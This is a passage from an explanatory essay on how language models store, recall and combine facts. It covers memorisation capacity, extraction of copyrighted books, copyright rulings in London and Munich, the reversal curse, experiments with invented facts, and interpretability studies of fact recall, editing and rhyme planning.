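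Allen-Zhu and Li found that language models can store at most 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. This limit held even after they rounded the parameters to 8 bits each, and the models could use the stored facts flexibly in other tasks. At that rate, a birthday takes up a little over four parameters. They also found that capacity depends on several factors, including training duration, which determines how often a model sees each fact. The 2-bit figure is therefore best read as the capacity of a model that has been trained on each fact enough times, and a model may not fully store a fact that it sees only once or twice.

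There are now three figures: 3.6 bits per parameter for random strings, 2 bits for facts, and about 1 bit from the requential coding of Qiu and colleagues. The first two are capacities. Researchers measured them by filling a network until it could store no more, either with strings it only had to reproduce or with facts it could also use. Requential coding gives an upper limit on how much a network has learned from ordinary text, including general patterns. That amount can easily be less than the network's capacity, and the 1-bit figure could also change for models trained on more text per parameter.

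### An 8-billion-parameter model

Morris and colleagues mention a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. It can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, at 3.6 bits per parameter, and 2 gigabytes of facts at 2 bits per parameter.

An English token averages roughly four characters, so 15 trillion tokens come to about 60 terabytes of plain text. The model therefore has room for about 0.006 per cent of its training text, or one bit for every 520 tokens. Morris and colleagues put the text at only 7 terabytes on disk, but even that is about 1,900 times what the model can hold. Chiang's imagined copy of the Web was one per cent of the original's size, which is over 150 times larger in proportion.

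The model can't be a copy of its whole training text, even a perfectly compressed one. This conclusion doesn't depend on the 3.6-bit figure, which is extrapolated from networks hundreds of times smaller. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 16 gigabytes. If the training text compressed as well as Wikipedia did with Chinchilla, to 8.3 per cent of its original size, it would still fill 5 terabytes, about 300 times as much space as the parameters.

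The calculation does leave room for many individual works. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters. At the same rate of compression, it would take about 180,000 bits, the capacity of about 50,000 parameters. That is less than a millionth of a model with 70 billion parameters.

### Books that models hold word for word

Some models contain whole novels. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models whose parameters anyone can download, using 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers are known to have trained on. They picked half of the books at random. The other half included popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

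For each book, the researchers took a passage of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They then moved forward ten characters and repeated this until the end of the book. The probability of producing all 50 tokens is the product of their individual probabilities, so it shrinks fast with length. A model that gave each correct token a 90 per cent chance would produce the whole sequence about once in 200 attempts.

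Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1 per cent chance of generating it, which requires an average probability of about 87 per cent per token. *Coverage* is the share of a book's characters that fall inside at least one extracted sequence.

That threshold, though it may look low, is far above what chance would produce. When Llama models were tested on books published after their training, no passage exceeded 10⁻¹³ per cent, apart from copyright notices and popular quotations. Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce only famous lines that appear all over the Internet, such as verses from the King James Bible.

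Coverage for Llama 3.1 70B was about 96 per cent for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 49 per cent for *The Alchemist*, 12.5 per cent for *Beloved* and below 2 per cent for most of the 200 books. The table gives coverage for two books at stricter thresholds. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors in the case against Meta.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, probability at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
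|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89 | 43.26 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48 | 4.40 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

All three models had trained on Books3, so training on a book is not enough for a model to memorise it. Averages hide how much memorisation varies. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of passages sampled from the whole collection, but essentially all of *1984*.

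The measure also misses some stored text. When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B 800 tokens of *Beloved* at a time instead of 50, coverage rose from 12.5 to nearly 80 per cent, so text that seems absent may only need a longer cue. But they could not extract some sections of other books, however much context they gave the model.

Coverage is made up of fragments, and extracting them requires already having half the book to use as prompts. So Cooper and colleagues tried to extract *Harry Potter* in one piece. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used software to search for the most probable continuation, 50 tokens at a time, feeding the output back into the model. Their only other help was to insert the next chapter heading when the model stopped at the end of a chapter. They obtained nearly the whole 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They describe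 this as an extreme case.

Duplication helps explain why this differs from the finding that models trained on large datasets complete passages from their training data no better than new ones. Morris and colleagues had removed duplicates, which are common on the Web. Cooper and colleagues suspected that popular books would be the most memorised for this reason, and they confirmed that the best-remembered passages of *Beloved* are quotations that many websites repeat. Developers' choices also matter, because models of similar size differ widely on the same book. On *The Alchemist*, Llama 3.1 70B reached 49 per cent, DeepSeek V1 67B 3.9 per cent and Qwen 2.5 72B 5.8 per cent.

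The knowledge-store account is literally correct for text like this, and more accurate than Chiang's picture of a machine that can only give the gist. Such text is a small fraction of the training text.

### Why rare facts fail

Repetition matters for facts too. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) cites earlier work by Kandpal and colleagues in which the number of documents about a fact predicted whether models got it right. Storage is part of the explanation, since a model that has seen a fact only once in training has had little chance to learn it. But there is also an argument that some errors would remain even with unlimited capacity.

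Krestnikov attributes to Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala the result that a calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate set by its training text. A model is *calibrated* if things it gives a 20 per cent probability turn out to be true 20 per cent of the time. The argument depends on facts that occur only once in that text.

Suppose the training text mentions people's birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions concern someone whose birthday comes up nowhere else. Take out one mention at random and check whether the other 999 contain the same fact. They fail to in 200 cases out of 1,000. So if the next document comes from the same source, there is about a 20 per cent chance that a birthday in it will be new. (Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.)

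A calibrated model must assign about 20 per cent of its probability to birthdays it has not seen. No pattern links a person to a date, so it can only spread that probability over the calendar, and each guess has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. When software samples text from these probabilities, nearly a fifth of the birthdays it produces will be wrong.

The argument applies only to arbitrary facts. A model that has learned to add can get a sum right even if that sum appeared once or never in the training text. The argument also assumes that the model has to name a date. An assistant can instead say that it doesn't know, if post-training has taught it to and something inside the network indicates which names it has learned. It can also search the Web, if its harness allows that.

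Rare facts are therefore a poor test of the two accounts. An agent without a search tool would also fail, because it couldn't work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning.

Frequency also doesn't explain what a model learns when documents disagree. Krestnikov trained small transformers on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the probability of the correct solution as a share of the total for that solution and all the wrong ones his error generator could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50 per cent.

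When the errors were random, the largest model (86 million parameters) scored 59 per cent. The smaller models scored below 50, partly because they assigned some probability to errors that never occurred. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, no model preferred the correct solution, and scores ranged from 43.5 to 48.8 per cent. Krestnikov says these scores fell below 50 because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter.

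A different false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in each problem, left the correct solution ahead, with 55.6 per cent in the 86-million-parameter model. So not every consistent error survives training as well as the truth, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception. The models were also small and the problems artificial. Still, the main comparison is what one would expect of a system that learns regularities in text, since such a system can retain a misconception as well as the truth when the two are equally common and orderly.

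### What two courts meant by "stored"

In November 2025, judges in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions about whether a model's parameters contain copies of the works in its training data, although they were answering different questions.

The London case, *Getty Images -v- Stability AI*, concerned the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty Images argued that Stability AI, which makes the model, had brought an "infringing copy" into the United Kingdom by making the parameters available there. The High Court judge Joanna Smith (2025) rejected this claim on 4 November. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, she held that the parameters "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of learned patterns and features.

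The two sides had not disputed this point, so it is not a finding about how such models work. *Getty Images v Stability AI*, by the law firm CMS, explains that Getty accepted that the parameters do not store any specific work. Getty argued that this made no difference, because making the parameters in the United Kingdom would have been an infringement. Smith held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work at some point.

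She gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* says a key question in the appeal is whether a model must store an actual copy of a work to count as an infringing copy. In 2026, Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the Court of Appeal would hear the case that week.

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine German songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics to train GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but the central dispute was whether the models stored them. OpenAI maintained that the models reflect statistical patterns and do not store specific texts. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, the deciding evidence was that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics almost exactly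 in response to simple requests, such as asking for the lyrics of a named song.

The Regional Court ruled for GEMA on 11 November. It held that a work can be fixed in a model as probability values, and that this counts as copying. GEMA did not have to show where in the parameters the lyrics were, only that the model could generate sequences in which the songs were recognisable. The court also rejected OpenAI's defence that the European exception for text and data mining applied. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* reports that the judges took this exception to cover temporary analysis, not lasting copies inside a model.

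The Munich test is close to the one Cooper and colleagues use, since both infer from a model's output that it stores a text. This inference is sound when the text is long and distinctive and the prompt does not supply it. It also applies to each work separately. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions, which require authors to share a common injury, are a bad fit for memorisation claims, because a model may store one author's book and hardly any of another's.

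The same Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno in July 2026. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, much as Chiang had. Suno disputes the ruling and is considering an appeal.

OpenAI has appealed against the GEMA judgment to the Munich Higher Regional Court, as Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright by AI music firm* reports. Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (2026) reports the company's objection that the judgment rests on a misunderstanding of the technology, because models do not store copies of their training data that anyone can simply retrieve. This is consistent with the measurements for most training text, but it is false as a general claim about language models, because Cooper and colleagues retrieved a novel from one with a four-word prompt.

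## Experiments that teach models invented facts

If a chatbot states that Joe Biden was born in an even year, it may have inferred this from his date of birth or repeated it from its training text. Outsiders usually can't tell which, because they can't search a commercial model's training data. Researchers avoid this problem by training models on invented facts. If they make up a person and write every sentence about her, they know exactly what the training data contains about her. They can then ask questions whose answers follow from those sentences but don't appear in them.

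### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned models on facts about invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*. Thirty facts always put the name before the description, thirty always put the description first, and thirty appeared in both orders so that the model could learn that such sentences are reversible. Each fact came in 30 wordings. The researchers then used new wordings to ask, in both directions, about the facts taught in only one order. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers from the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters.

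| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

(The 50 per cent is partly an effect of the scoring, since it is harder to reproduce a whole description exactly than a name.)

The model had not learned the reversed facts at all. Given a description, it assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the same dataset. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and increasing the dataset from about 3,000 examples to 40,000 made no difference. But models can easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so the failure does not come from a general inability to infer "B is A" from "A is B".

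The likely cause is that the models are trained to predict each word from the words before it. Training on the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" raises P(*Abyssal Melodies* | Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of). The reverse question depends on P(Uriah Hawthorne | the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is), which the sentence does not raise because the name comes before the title. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives the same explanation. Berglund and colleagues suggest that each update may add information about the music to the network's representation of the composer. Adding information about the composer to the representation of the music would also be sensible, but it would not improve the prediction the network is currently making.

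A database of names and descriptions can be searched by either, and a person with the sentence in front of them could also answer both ways. The fine-tuned model can't, and is more like someone who knows a poem by heart and can supply the next line but not the previous one. In a test by Allen-Zhu and Li, GPT-4 gave the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9 per cent of the time and the preceding sentence 0.8 per cent. It could give the preceding verse of the Bible, though, by writing down a verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with that number.

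Berglund and colleagues looked for the same effect with real people. They asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded on 79 per cent of requests, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. When they gave it each of those parents and asked for the celebrity child, it succeeded only 33 per cent of the time, even with ten attempts per question. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented celebrities, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 trained on, and the company may have trained it not to discuss private individuals. Llama base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

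### Whether newer models still fail

*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. Well-known facts appear in both orders, which hides the failure, but an obscure fact may appear in only one.

In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) repeated the celebrity experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model from 2025. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model failed on reversed questions even with 16 attempts. It improved after they trained it to write a chain of thought about what it had learned. When asked to name the free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken, it went through the names it had learned one at a time, recalled each person's description and rejected those that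 did not fit. It still recalled each fact from name to description, the direction in which it had learned them, and had not learned to reverse them.

Guessing and checking works only if the model guesses the right name, so the researchers had also trained it to produce random names from the dataset. The model also made mistakes when checking. Its accuracy on a single attempt stayed low, well below its accuracy when the facts were in its prompt.

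Changes to training can reduce models' failure on reversed questions. Golovneva and colleagues greatly improved performance on such questions by training models on text in both directions, reversing the word order but keeping chosen phrases such as names intact. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a one-billion-parameter model's success rate from near zero to 50 per cent by changing its fine-tuning data. Allen-Zhu and Li called the failure a fundamental limitation of generative language models, which now looks too strong, at least if it means that no change of training can remove it.

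It is less clear that these repairs give a model a single fact that it can use in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on sentences with a missing word, each followed by the complete version, so the model had to predict the word from the text on both sides. Accuracy on reversed celebrity facts rose from near zero to 45 per cent. When the missing word was never the name, accuracy dropped back to zero.

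They then compared the numbers inside the network for a fact and for its reversal, and found them far apart. A simple classifier could not distinguish a fact paired with its own reversal from a fact paired with an unrelated one. The model seemed to have stored the reversal as a separate fact instead of learning to derive it from the original. The analysis covered few facts and would miss a more complicated link between the two, but it fits the result with the gaps, where the model learned only the directions it had been trained on.

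### Facts a model can recite but not use

Berglund and colleagues supplied many wordings of each fact, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li studied what happens when a model sees only one. They wrote six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people, giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained small transformers from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

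The models learned the biographies almost perfectly. Given the text up to a particular detail, they predicted its first token correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. But they answered only 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly, and more than half of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. Rewriting the biographies fixed this, but larger networks and over a thousand passes through the data did not.

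| Training text for each person | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7 |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41 |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6 |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each detail from the network's last layer at different points in a biography. When the network had been trained on one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer nearly 100 per cent of the time at the word just before the employer's name, but only about 2 per cent of the time before that. In effect, the network had learned that someone born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton who studied communications at MIT works for Meta. It had not connected Meta with the name Anya Briar Forger, and a question includes only the name. When the network had been trained on five shuffled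 versions of each biography, classifiers could read all six details as soon as the name had appeared.

Shuffling probably works because it makes the other details unreliable as cues. The birth date may now come after the employer, so the network predicts better if it ties everything to the name. Giving only some of the people several biographies improved accuracy for the others too, which may be how models learn facts about real people who have only one page on the Web. Including question-and-answer text in the original training also raised accuracy, to 86.6 per cent with a single biography each. However, *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found with similar biographies that models did not learn facts below a certain frequency at all, and that this threshold was higher for smaller models.

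A model can recall a fact and still fail to use it in a simple calculation. Allen-Zhu and Li took a model that could give nearly everyone's birth month and fine-tuned it to say whether the month was even or odd. After 10,000 examples, it was right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When it wrote the month down first, it was right 94 per cent of the time. They also ranked 100 fields of study arbitrarily and asked the model which of two people had studied the higher-ranked field. After training on examples from 50,000 people, it was right 54 per cent of the time without writing the fields down and 99.6 per cent of the time when it wrote them down first.

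GPT-4 had similar trouble. It knew the birth dates of the people in one test almost perfectly, but when it had to say straight away which of two people born between 1900 and 1910 was older, it scored 52.3 per cent. The same model could say whether the sum of two small numbers was even without writing out the sum. It could do silent arithmetic on numbers in the prompt, but not reliably on numbers it had to recall first. (These tests date from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show how well current models do.)

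### The same facts in the prompt and in the parameters

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts with putting those facts in its prompt, using the same test questions. On the reversed celebrity facts, the fine-tuned model scored near zero, while the model with the dataset in its prompt was almost always right. The fine-tuned model tended to choose names that had come at the end of a sentence in training, regardless of the description.

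The gap was smaller for comparisons between nonsense creatures, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and larger for syllogisms. For example, a model should conclude from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning gave better results than guessing, but Lampinen and colleagues point out that a model can get some kinds of syllogism right just by associating words that appear near each other.

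They also found an exception to the reversal curse. One dataset described the properties and relations of 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words in place of the real ones. The model fine-tuned on it did better than chance on reversals. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may never have seen "eagles are a type of bird", but it may have seen that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to reach the answer. Chaudhry and colleagues later tested reversals with and without such related facts, and their reasoning model did much better with them than when it had only the original sentence to work from.

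With either method, including putting the facts in the prompt, the model struggled to infer a category's other properties when the dataset included only the larger category it belonged to.

Lampinen and colleagues used the advantage of the prompt to improve fine-tuning. They put the dataset in a model's prompt, asked it to write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, and added the results to the training data. The fine-tuned model then often did better than one with the original facts in its prompt. So the parameters can store the conclusions if they are drawn before training. But the inferences have to be generated again for each new set of facts. When Chaudhry and colleagues added inferences to one fine-tuning dataset but not to a second, the added inferences didn't improve the model's performance on the second.

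### Joining two separately learned facts

In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on pairs of invented facts, such as the name of a person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace, then asked questions that required combining the two. The models could answer when they used a chain of thought. Without one, they did no better than chance if the two facts came from separate documents, but they succeeded if the facts had appeared together in training or in the prompt. In a later version of the work, models could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one learned in pretraining. The complete failure therefore applies to pairs of newly learned facts, and models' greater exposure to real facts may explain the difference.

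Much longer training can change the result. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts and some of the conclusions that followed from combining them. The networks first memorised their training data and did badly on new conclusions. Long after that, they began to get new conclusions right without writing out any steps, a delayed improvement known as *grokking*. For two-step chains, this worked only with facts that had appeared in other chains during training, and not with facts the network had only seen on their own. Comparisons, such as which of two people is older, worked with both kinds of fact.

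A chain of thought avoids the need for this kind of training. Chaudhry and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a few worked examples and then rewarded correct answers to questions about its newly learned facts. On syllogisms, it became nearly as accurate as a model with the entire dataset in its prompt, and the skill transferred to a second set of facts that wasn't used in the reward training. Writing down the first fact puts it in the model's context, where the model can use it to look up the second. This is similar to Kambhampati's comparison of the chain of thought to mumbling to jog one's memory, but the exact words seem to matter in these tasks because the second step depends on the name produced by the first.

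### Inferring a fact that no document states

Given these failures, models do surprisingly well on a task that looks harder. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on distances between known cities and a city with a made-up label. Each document gave a single distance, and none named the unknown city. Afterwards the model could identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, without a chain of thought and with none of the distances in its prompt.

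In other tasks, models trained on the results of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased. Models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs from an unknown function could write a definition of it and compute its inverse. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated hidden structures. But fine-tuning generally worked better than putting examples in the prompt, the opposite of what Lampinen and colleagues found for reversals and syllogisms.

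A model can work out that an unknown city is Paris but fail to name Daphne Barrington when asked who directed a film, plausibly because only the first inference helps with training. If the network makes its representation of the unknown city similar to its representation of Paris, it can predict hundreds of distances better at once. Reversing a sentence about Barrington would not improve its prediction of any training document, and neither would combining the facts of who a person's spouse is and where that spouse was born.

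This explanation also fits the biography and grokking experiments. In the biographies, tying facts to names became useful once the order of the sentences varied. In the grokking experiment, the training data contained conclusions that the network could predict by combining facts. But none of the experiments tests the explanation across all these cases, and it doesn't explain why fine-tuning on facts about thirty celebrities in both orders failed to teach models to reverse facts in general.

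### What this means for the two accounts

The knowledge-store account needs a narrower definition of a query. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded from the reversal results that language models cannot be used as databases, and it is still sensible not to use them that way for facts held only in the parameters. What a user can retrieve depends on the order and wording in which the fact appeared in the training data, and a model can store a sentence word for word without being able to answer a question about it. Shalizi's description of prompting as conditioning explains this better than the comparison to a searchable archive. Different text tends to follow a name than a description, so there is no reason to expect the two to be equally useful as prompts.

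The unknown city is harder for this account to explain. None of the new documents identified the city as Paris, so the model cannot have retrieved that answer from them. A defender can fairly reply that the model found a compact way to record the distances, and that "this is Paris" is the shortest such record. But the record then works like Chiang's calculator, producing answers that the text never stated.

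The evidence that language models reason is strongest when the facts are in the prompt or the model's own chain of thought. Models can then reverse, combine and compare facts, even when the facts are new and the words are nonsense. The evidence is much weaker when a model must recall facts and combine them without writing out the steps, although the grokking results show that networks can learn to do this under the right conditions. People also reason better with notes, but someone who had learned that Barrington directed a film would not have to guess when asked who directed it. A language model is therefore a less unified reasoner than the agent account suggests, because learning a fact does not by itself make it available for all the inferences it supports.

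These experiments provide little evidence about the goal claim, because answering questions about invented people does not require wanting anything. They are more relevant to how much a model's beliefs could explain. On most theories of belief, someone who believes that Barrington directed the film will use that belief whether asked who directed the film or what Barrington directed. A model fine-tuned on that fact uses it to answer only one of these questions, so anyone who attributes the belief to the model has to specify the prompts under which it holds.

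## How facts are recalled and combined inside the network

Anyone who has a model's parameters can record the numbers the network computes while producing an answer, change some of them, and see whether the answer changes. Researchers have used this method to study how a network completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and whether it gets from Dallas to the state capital, Austin, directly or by first identifying Texas.

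### Feed-forward layers as memories

Feed-forward layers contain about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that each of these layers has the form of a memory made of keys and values. A key is a list of numbers that the layer compares with x, the numbers at the current token's position. A value is a list of numbers that the layer can add to its output. Leaving out a constant term, the output is

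FF(x) = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ,

where kᵢ and vᵢ are the i-th key and value, x · kᵢ measures how well the key matches, and f turns negative matches into zero. A key that matches well adds a lot of its value to the output, and one that matches badly adds nothing.

Any network of this shape fits the formula, whatever it has learned, so the researchers had to check what the keys respond to. They took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys. For each key, they found the 25 pieces of training text that matched it best and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to wording, such as text ending in "substitutes", while those in the upper layers responded more to subject matter, such as television shows. In the upper layers, a key's value also tended to favour the token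 that came next in the matching text. The value's top-ranked token was exactly that token for only about 3.5 per cent of keys, compared with the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance.

A knowledge store could be built this way, but each layer blends hundreds of partial matches instead of finding one matching record. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 memories in a layer. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every memory in it.

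### The recall of one fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced the whole process in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, and in GPT-J, which has 6 billion. They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models correctly completed with "Apple", and found three steps in the process.

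First, the early feed-forward layers add information about the subject at the last token of its name. The researchers saw this by converting the numbers at that position into a ranking of vocabulary words. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". By the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. When the researchers cancelled the output of ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at that position, this share fell by about 88 per cent. When they cancelled the attention layers instead, it fell by less than 30 per cent.

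Second, attention carries information about the relation, here "is owned by", to the end of the sentence, where the model will make its prediction. Third, higher attention layers use the relation to pick out the right detail about the subject. In 68 per cent of the GPT-2 queries, the output of at least one attention layer had the model's final answer as its top word. The answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's representation just before this, so the attention layers were selecting it and not just passing it along. Blocking attention from the end of the sentence to the subject in these layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent.

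In the Space Needle example, the model retrieves many associations at the name, including Seattle. The words "is in downtown" indicate that a place comes next, and attention selects the city. This sequence is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments on invented biographies, where models could answer questions about a person only if the details were already readable from the model's internal state at the person's name. It may also help explain the reversal curse, since a description of a person will not match the same keys as the person's name.

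The study covered only facts that the models got right, and converting internal numbers into words is approximate, especially in the early layers. The study also found that attention layers store some facts themselves. In about 30 per cent of the successful extractions in GPT-2, an attention layer's parameters linked the subject directly to the answer.

### Tracing and editing a fact

A year earlier, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) had tried to find where a fact is inside the network using *causal tracing*, a method that runs the model three times. In the first run, they leave the input unchanged and save all the internal numbers. In the second, they add random noise to the tokens "Space Needle", so the model probably stops answering "Seattle". In the third, which they repeat for different locations, they keep the noise but restore the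 saved numbers at a single token and layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those numbers carried information that matters for the answer.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer in GPT-2 by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the numbers in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At that token, feed-forward layers contributed up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about the subject, and attention then copies those facts to the end of the sentence.

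To test this, they rewrote a fact. They treated one matrix W in a middle feed-forward layer as a memory that turns keys into values. By averaging over texts that ended in "Space Needle", they obtained a key k\* for the name, and then searched for a value v\* that would make the model predict "Paris". The new matrix Ŵ had to turn k\* into v\* while disturbing the other memories as little as possible. The solution is

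Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ,

where C summarises the keys that the layer usually receives and Λ is proportional to the gap between the old value and the new one. On a test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with 22.2 per cent before editing.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) argued that a successful edit does not confirm where a fact is stored. Researchers can also change a fact by editing layers where causal tracing does not place it, so success does not show that the edited layer was necessary or the best choice. There was already a hint of this in Meng and colleagues' results, where ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer installed the new answer 99.6 per cent of the time. An edit can override the old fact with a stronger signal without changing the place where the network stores it.

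The other objection is that editing one fact often leaves related facts unchanged. If the Space Needle is in Paris, it is also in France, and a tourist in Seattle can't visit it that afternoon. Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested for such consequences and found that the main editing methods often failed to update them. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked best, as it often did in the experiments with invented facts. Someone who came to believe that the Space Needle was in Paris would revise many other beliefs too, so the edits seem to change an association between a name and a word more than they change a belief.

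This early work used models far smaller than today's, and later studies support some of it. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found the keys and values almost as easy to interpret as the output of sparse autoencoders, a newer tool that uses a separate network to split a model's internal activity into recognisable pieces. The early findings about where facts are stored have held up less well. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early feed-forward layers play a key part in how GPT-type models recall facts, but in Alibaba's Qwen models, facts are concentrated more in the attention layers. Editing methods still have trouble with the consequences of a changed fact, and *ChainEdit* (2025) calls combining an edited fact with existing chains of reasoning the most challenging category of the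 problem.

### From Dallas to Austin

Both accounts can explain how a network recalls one fact. Combining two facts is a better test, because the network could either work through the intermediate step or have stored the final answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the intermediate step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, where they work. They first built a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers from units called *features*, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable idea, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they then drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features influenced which others and how strongly.

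One prompt required the model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The word "capital" separately activated features that promote naming a capital city. Together, the Texas and capital features raised the probability of "Austin". The graph also had a path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so part of the answer came from simple association.

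The researchers then suppressed the model's Texas features and switched on features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned only Dallas, so a stored link between its words and "Austin" would not have produced that answer. The network must have been using its representation of the state to find the capital.

This is good evidence for the reasoning claim, although the conclusion is hardly new, since many documents mention both Dallas and Austin. Claude combined the facts without writing out the intermediate step, which models could not do with two invented facts learned separately. Claude probably succeeded because Dallas and Texas appear in many different combinations in ordinary text.

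In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison highlights another result from the same work, in which the same prompt in three languages activated similar circuits. If the network recorded only wording, there would be no reason to expect this similarity.

### Planning a rhyme

Claude appears to choose a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it, even though it predicts one token at a time. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and examined it as it wrote the second line of the couplet. Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before it began the second line, which then ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed those features there, Claude wrote a different line, ending in "habit".

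So the model had chosen a likely ending and wrote the earlier words to fit it. Next-token training allows this and may reward it, because knowing that a line will end in "rabbit" makes the words before it easier to predict. Shalizi's statement that language models do not plan is therefore too strong, at least if choosing an ending and building a sentence towards it counts as planning. But the plan lasted for one line and served the task in the prompt, so it provides little evidence about whether a model has goals that last from one task to the next.

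### How a model recognises a name

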